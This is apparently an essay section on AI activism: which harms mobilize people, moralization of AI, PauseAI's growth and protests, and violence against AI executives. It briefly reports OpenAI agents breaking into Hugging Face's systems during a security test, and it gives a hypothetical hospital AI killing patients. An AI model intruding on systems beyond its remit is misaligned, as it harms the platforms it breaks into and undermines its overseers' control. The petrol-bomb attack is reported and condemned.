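The group describes the result in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, using 11 arguments about harms that ranged from job losses and biased algorithms to surveillance and human extinction. Participants spent time reading, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage came top and extinction last. On the trial's index, these were the scores for four of the harms:

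| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores rank the arguments against each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that the extinction argument moved 14% of its readers. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing is a small commitment. If each person read about only one harm, each group had roughly 300 members, so small differences in the ranking could be due to chance.

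Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was, as Jasper's distinction between outrage and dread would predict. However, the researchers randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so anger may not have caused the action. People who anger easily may also be more willing to sign petitions.

The trial also shows that worry is a poor predictor of protest. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research, and infers that warfare is the issue most likely to cause a movement. But the environment made people most willing to act. Waging Nonviolence suggests this is because every data centre needs a planning application, a water permit and approval from officials who can refuse it. In Maryland, a beauty salon worker quit her job and led a successful fight for a moratorium. She resembles Jasper's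 newcomers more than most people in the chatbot cases do, although she too had a local stake.

None of the 11 arguments seems to have featured a bereaved family, and harm to relationships is only a loose substitute for that. Trippenbach and colleagues did include children in their message test, and found that children and jobs had the highest potential to mobilize people. News can also change which harms people respond to. In the week when the Grok scandal drew the most attention, anger about child safety surged in the British trial participants' written comments.

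A replication would be useful partly because one of Social Change Lab's funders, the Climate Emergency Fund, has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits how much the funder's interest could have shaped the result.

### Moral objections that came before the deaths

Many people object to AI on moral grounds without joining anything. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, measured this (its findings appear in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that they treated AI as a moral matter somewhat more than they did vaccines or genetically modified food. Moralization of AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's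 launch in late 2022, before any of the three deaths became news, so the deaths didn't start it.

The researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans. Most opponents of AI said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. People who moralized one use of AI (art, chatbots, legal tools or romantic companions) tended to moralize the others. An increase of one standard deviation in the moralization score predicted a 42% drop in actual use of AI, and the conviction preceded the behaviour by up to 573 days. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than five people in six.

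Giving up chatbots is not yet mobilization, though. Michael Inzlicht, who supervised the research, stresses in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralize AI are a loud minority. They are also hard for both kinds of campaigner to win over. Better parental controls would not satisfy people who object to AI even when it is safe, and they may not care much about arguments for a halt based on AI's dangers.

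### Does concern carry over to extinction?

*AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small movement divided between people who work on present harms and people who prioritize the risk of extinction. Some of those focused on extinction hope to use concern about present harms to recruit people. A parent who learns that a company cannot make a chatbot reliably safe for her son may start to wonder what else the company cannot control.

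A former organiser for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, once expected people who got involved for any reason to end up worrying about extinction. The organiser compared them to people who turn vegan for the environment and often come to care about animals. After about a year of soul-searching at PauseAI, the organiser concluded the opposite. The organisers of a Facebook group of some 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art had agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser now thinks a protest can address a current issue, such as a company's broken safety promise, as long as extinction remains the main focus.

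This is one person's experience, and it involved artists and copyright rather than parents whose children had died. But it is an actual attempt, and the optimists mostly have none to cite. The moralization study supports them a little, since it shows that people who object to one use of AI tend to object to others. But the study didn't cover extinction, and some people who worry about present harms think the argument that AI could cause extinction is wrong and refuse to join a movement built on it. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and America, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. This suggests that the two causes don't have to compete for concern, but it doesn't show that a person who starts by worrying about chatbots will end up worrying about extinction.

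Laws prompted by chatbot deaths may be easier to extend to other AI risks than the activism behind them. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing a great deal of online material about self-harm. Her father's campaign helped produce the Online Safety Act, which regulates far more than the content she saw. A law passed because of chatbot deaths could likewise require testing, incident reports and outside audits, which regulators could later apply to more dangerous systems, even if nobody changed their mind about extinction. Such a law would still fall well short of halting AI development.

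Using these deaths to recruit also raises an ethical objection. Suppose a campaign against superintelligence printed Adam Raine's photograph on its leaflets. His parents have asked for a safe product, so the leaflet would use their grief for a cause they had not chosen. It might also mislead recruits into thinking they were joining a campaign about children. Campaigners can reply that the families went public to prevent further deaths, and that the connection to their own cause is real. In their complaint, the Raines blame a rush to beat a competitor, and many people who fear extinction blame the same kind of rush. That is a good reply if the campaigners have asked the family and told recruits their actual aim. Leading with extinction, as the former organiser recommends, would avoid misleading recruits, but the family would still have to agree.

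## How does PauseAI gain members, and should it count on the next shock?

PauseAI asks people to act to prevent human extinction, the harm that moved readers least in Social Change Lab's trial. PauseAI has still grown from one founder in 2023 to groups in more than 15 countries, and a London newspaper reported that tens of thousands of people signed up soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation. It is less clear how many of them will do anything more, or whether a campaign should plan around another event like it.

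### What PauseAI is

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, first became worried about AI after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He founded PauseAI in May 2023, the month of Hinton's interview. It began with weekly calls and a server on the chat platform Discord. Volunteers in other countries handed out flyers or approached politicians on their own, and some of their groups grew into national chapters. Maxime Fournes, who had worked in machine learning for about ten years, now runs the organisation with a small paid staff. By mid-2026 it had operated for three years on less than $600,000 in total.

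PauseAI wants a binding international treaty that would stop the training of the most capable AI systems, with a permanent body to enforce it. It does not ask any country to stop alone. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British chapter, thinks this is easier to ask for than what climate campaigners want, because nobody has to use less energy and companies would only have to not build the next generation of AI (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

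PauseAI US, founded by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation from PauseAI and has its own leaders. Outsiders often confuse the two, and some critics argue that people will judge each by the other's conduct as long as they share a name.

PauseAI's membership figures are patchy. In mid-2026 it claimed thousands of supporters and volunteers, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. The French chapter, one of the strongest, had just over a hundred paying members.

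### How people came to join

Nobody appears to have published a survey of PauseAI's members like the one behind Jasper and Poulsen's 1995 article, so there are no figures on how many first heard of PauseAI through the news, a video or a book, and how many through a friend. The evidence consists of a handful of personal stories, mostly from people who lead groups or agreed to speak to journalists.

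The story most like Wrenn's comes from outside PauseAI. John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years earlier. Then he came across a 2023 Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. The article alone seems to have recruited him, and he now runs a non-profit that explains the danger to ordinary people.

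Elmore also had a sudden shock when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation. She quit her job in another field and founded PauseAI US months later. But she had thought for years about whether machines could master language, and she believes she had done most of the thinking before the shock. Her experience supports Jasper's later view that a shock activates what is already in a person's mind. It supports his emphasis on outrage less well, since what she saw involved no wrong done to anybody.

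Fournes took much longer. After he became convinced of the danger in 2023, he spent about six months working out where he could be most useful, then chose PauseAI. A maths teacher who helped found the Australian chapter joined after reading about AI risk online and discussing it privately.

Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who had hoped to extend human life. The more she learned about AI, the more she feared it would kill everyone before she grew old, and she put her degree on hold. Rehman helped to organise an emergency protest when Coxon resigned. By Huck's account she already held these fears, so Coxon's warning seems to have given a committed person something urgent to do. Gould described shocks of this kind among gay and lesbian activists.

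PauseAI also draws on existing communities. Its German organisers look for local leaders partly among people already involved in AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. PauseAI assumes that people join through friends, so it trains organisers to train others, who then recruit among people who trust them.

It bases this partly on the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign in which volunteers, many of them students, went to Mississippi to register Black voters. McAdam compared applicants who went with applicants who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, and the main differences were that those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of organising. Including people who dropped out makes the study stronger than a survey of activists. However, everyone in it had already applied,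 so it cannot show what first interested them. News might lead someone to PauseAI's website, even if whether she turns up might still depend on a friend.

PauseAI could easily find out how it gains members by asking on its application form where people first heard of the group and whom they already knew in it. At 200 applicants a month, it would have more than 2,000 answers in a year, most of them from people who had not yet spent years retelling the story of how they joined.

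### Did the shocks of 2026 raise membership?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a warning shot. Unlike Hinton's warning, it was a real incident with a company to blame, so it is a fair test of whether such events recruit people.

No published figures show that PauseAI's membership rose in July or August. Their absence is weak evidence against an effect, because PauseAI had only recently begun to count participants in its campaigns. A week after Coxon resigned, Miller told Foot that the British chapter had grown steadily for three years and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". He credited Coxon with the change.

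But Foot attributes the new sign-ups to both the warnings of extinction and stories about rogue agents hacking companies. The break-in may have made Coxon easier to believe two months later. Without monthly figures for the summer, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Foot gives no source for the figure of "tens of thousands" and does not explain what signing up involved. If it meant joining a mailing list, the figure is hard to compare with the 200 people a month who had applied to volunteer. Still, even a tenth of the reported sign-ups would be a large jump for such a small organisation, and the figure is the best evidence so far that news of extinction risk can bring in strangers.

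Protests are a harder test, because people have to leave home. On 15 September the British chapter protested outside Downing Street, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) connects the protest to Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk. Two days later, about two dozen people came to a protest at a technology conference, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). Coxon's posts had reached a huge audience by then, but a protest in the same city in March, under the same slogan, had drawn at least as many people and perhaps several times more.

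Larger events came later. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covers a nationwide American protest on 20 October, and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) gives figures for two more.

| Protest | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK's first, London, 2023 | 2 | Foot |
| PauseAI and groups concerned with present harms, London, February 2026 | about 300 | PauseAI |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March 2026 | a few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
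| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | about two dozen | Torrez |
| PauseAI rally, 21 November 2026 | around 1,000 | Mills |
| Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London, 5 December 2026 | hundreds | Mills |

PauseAI's largest crowd roughly tripled between February and November, but the crowds were already growing quickly before Coxon resigned. If attendance had kept growing at the average rate that took it from two people in 2023 to 300 in early 2026, it would have passed 1,000 by November anyway. This projection uses only two data points, and the figure of 1,000 comes from a small AI news site. Even so, we can't tell from the rally whether the shock increased turnout.

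Also, far more people sign up than turn out. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 people, so a rally of 1,000 would be at most 5% of them, and some of those who came must already have been members.

### Preparing for a shock or waiting for one

PauseAI's leaders think a shock can help only a movement that already exists, because somebody has to be ready to answer the emails, run the meetings and tell politicians what to do. They borrow the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. In such a moment, a single event brings in far more people than a movement normally attracts and makes unlikely reforms briefly possible. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for such moments, and first used it when Anthropic released its Mythos model in 2026.

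Supporters of this view point to Germany after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. People everywhere saw the disaster, but there were mass protests in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, and little protest in many other countries. The comparison is useful because the shock was the same and the organisations differed, but the countries also differed in other ways, such as how many people already opposed nuclear power.

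The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is another favourite example. Activists had questioned the technology since the 1980s without interesting many people. The mad cow crisis broke out in March 1996, GM crops arrived in Europe, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed the products, and from 1999 European governments approved no new GM crops for several years.

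None of those events showed that GM food had hurt anyone, so a trigger event need not be a warning shot. For AI, a strike by safety researchers might have a similar effect. But anti-GM campaigners stepped up their protests as the news broke, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. They also had allies that PauseAI lacks, including Green parties in several governments, and individual countries could ban the crops without waiting for a treaty.

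Sceptics doubt that years of small protests are necessary. They cite the crowds that protested against an American internet piracy bill and against the rebuilding of Stuttgart's railway station, which they say formed after little organising on those issues. A group that has stayed small for years may even make its cause look unpopular. The usual reply is that Stuttgart's protesters could draw on decades of German environmental activism. If that is right, turning a shock into protest requires experienced organisers to be available, but they don't have to belong to PauseAI.

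Elmore objects instead to hoping that a small disaster will persuade the public so that campaigners don't have to. She thinks it callous to hope for deaths, and she doubts that people would understand what had happened. In her example, an AI that manages hospital equipment kills thousands of intensive-care patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time, and the first reports blame a power cut or a faulty update. Some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and others are arguing about end-of-life care.

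The writer Gwern argues that people call an incident a "warning shot" only if they already take the larger danger seriously. People call an incident that does serious harm a disaster, and they can dismiss any other as a bug that engineers will fix. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this. OpenAI used the term, but there is no sign that the public rushed to join anything until a person explained the danger two months later.

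Elmore advises teaching people a general view of AI risk now, so that they recognise a warning when it comes. Her position is close to PauseAI's, since PauseAI also wants the work done in advance. In practice, they would differ only over what to hold in reserve. An organisation that expects a sudden opportunity should save some money and staff time and have a draft law ready, whereas one that expects slow persuasion should spend what it has.

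The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne go further and propose using accidents to win a ban on advanced AI. Sterri and Skjelbred object that people whose plan depends on accidents have a reason to welcome them, and perhaps to care less about preventing small ones. Responding to accidents is not itself the ethical problem, since safety laws have often followed disasters. Their practical objection is that the plan needs an accident large enough to frighten governments but small enough to leave them able to act, and nobody can arrange that.

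Sterri and Skjelbred look to job losses instead. Job losses affect many people, they recur, and workers can usually name the employer responsible. Huck reports that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in the autumn of 2026. Job losses also scored well above extinction in Social Change Lab's trial. PauseAI has already run a campaign on the subject, and its French chapter held demonstrations in three cities. But a worker who loses her job may want compensation or retraining more than a halt to AI development, and the failed attempt to interest artists in extinction is a reason for caution.

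### Keeping the people who come

A shock brings people in when they are upset, and staying upset is hard. Rehman told Huck that she cries about AI a few times a week. Many of the animal rights activists Wrenn interviewed avoided shocking material to protect themselves. A belief that everyone may die soon is harder to avoid than a photograph of a slaughterhouse. A group like PauseAI may therefore have to spend more of its time on friendship and practical tasks than on repeating the warning.

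New members also need to know what to do. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician. At the meeting, an aide said that AI was not the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer left confused and demoralised. The chapter now gives newcomers sample emails and offers to send an experienced member to the first meeting. These measures are less dramatic than a viral resignation, but they give new members a way to act, which is the fifth step drawn from Jasper's account.

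Shocks affect organisations as well as individuals, a subject that El Kurd, Abrahams and colleagues have studied in the Palestinian movement. Even before Coxon resigned, PauseAI said that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in. At the time it needed about $300,000 a year to survive, and it expected to run out of money in October 2026. It was still holding rallies in November, when Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described groups of this kind as very underfunded. Gates used to run such a group and is not a neutral source. Still, the surge came close to when PauseAI had expected to run out of money, and an organisation that closes a month after a shock will lose most of the people it gained.

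### Outrage and violence

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house.

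Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an earlier lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices over a threat. The person who allegedly made the threat was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, another group that opposes superintelligence. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

Transformer suggests that the April attack may have been foreseeable, because campaigners had spread fear of extinction before they built a broad movement to channel it. It notes that decades of alarming messages about the climate have not produced comparable attacks on oil executives, and argues that organising gives angry people something better to do. This is plausible, but it is an opinion. Anyone could post on PauseAI's Discord server, and the suspect's 34 messages there do not show that PauseAI influenced him or could have stopped him.

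The reaction to the attack is a clearer warning for campaigners. Strangers on Instagram and Reddit joked about it approvingly, some under their own names, and one asked where to donate to a bail fund. Many seemed angry at a rich executive rather than worried about extinction. Jasper and Gamson both thought that anger needs someone to blame, but campaigners who name individuals cannot control what every listener does with the name. They can direct anger at a company's decisions or a government's failure to regulate, and refuse to excuse threats. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language.
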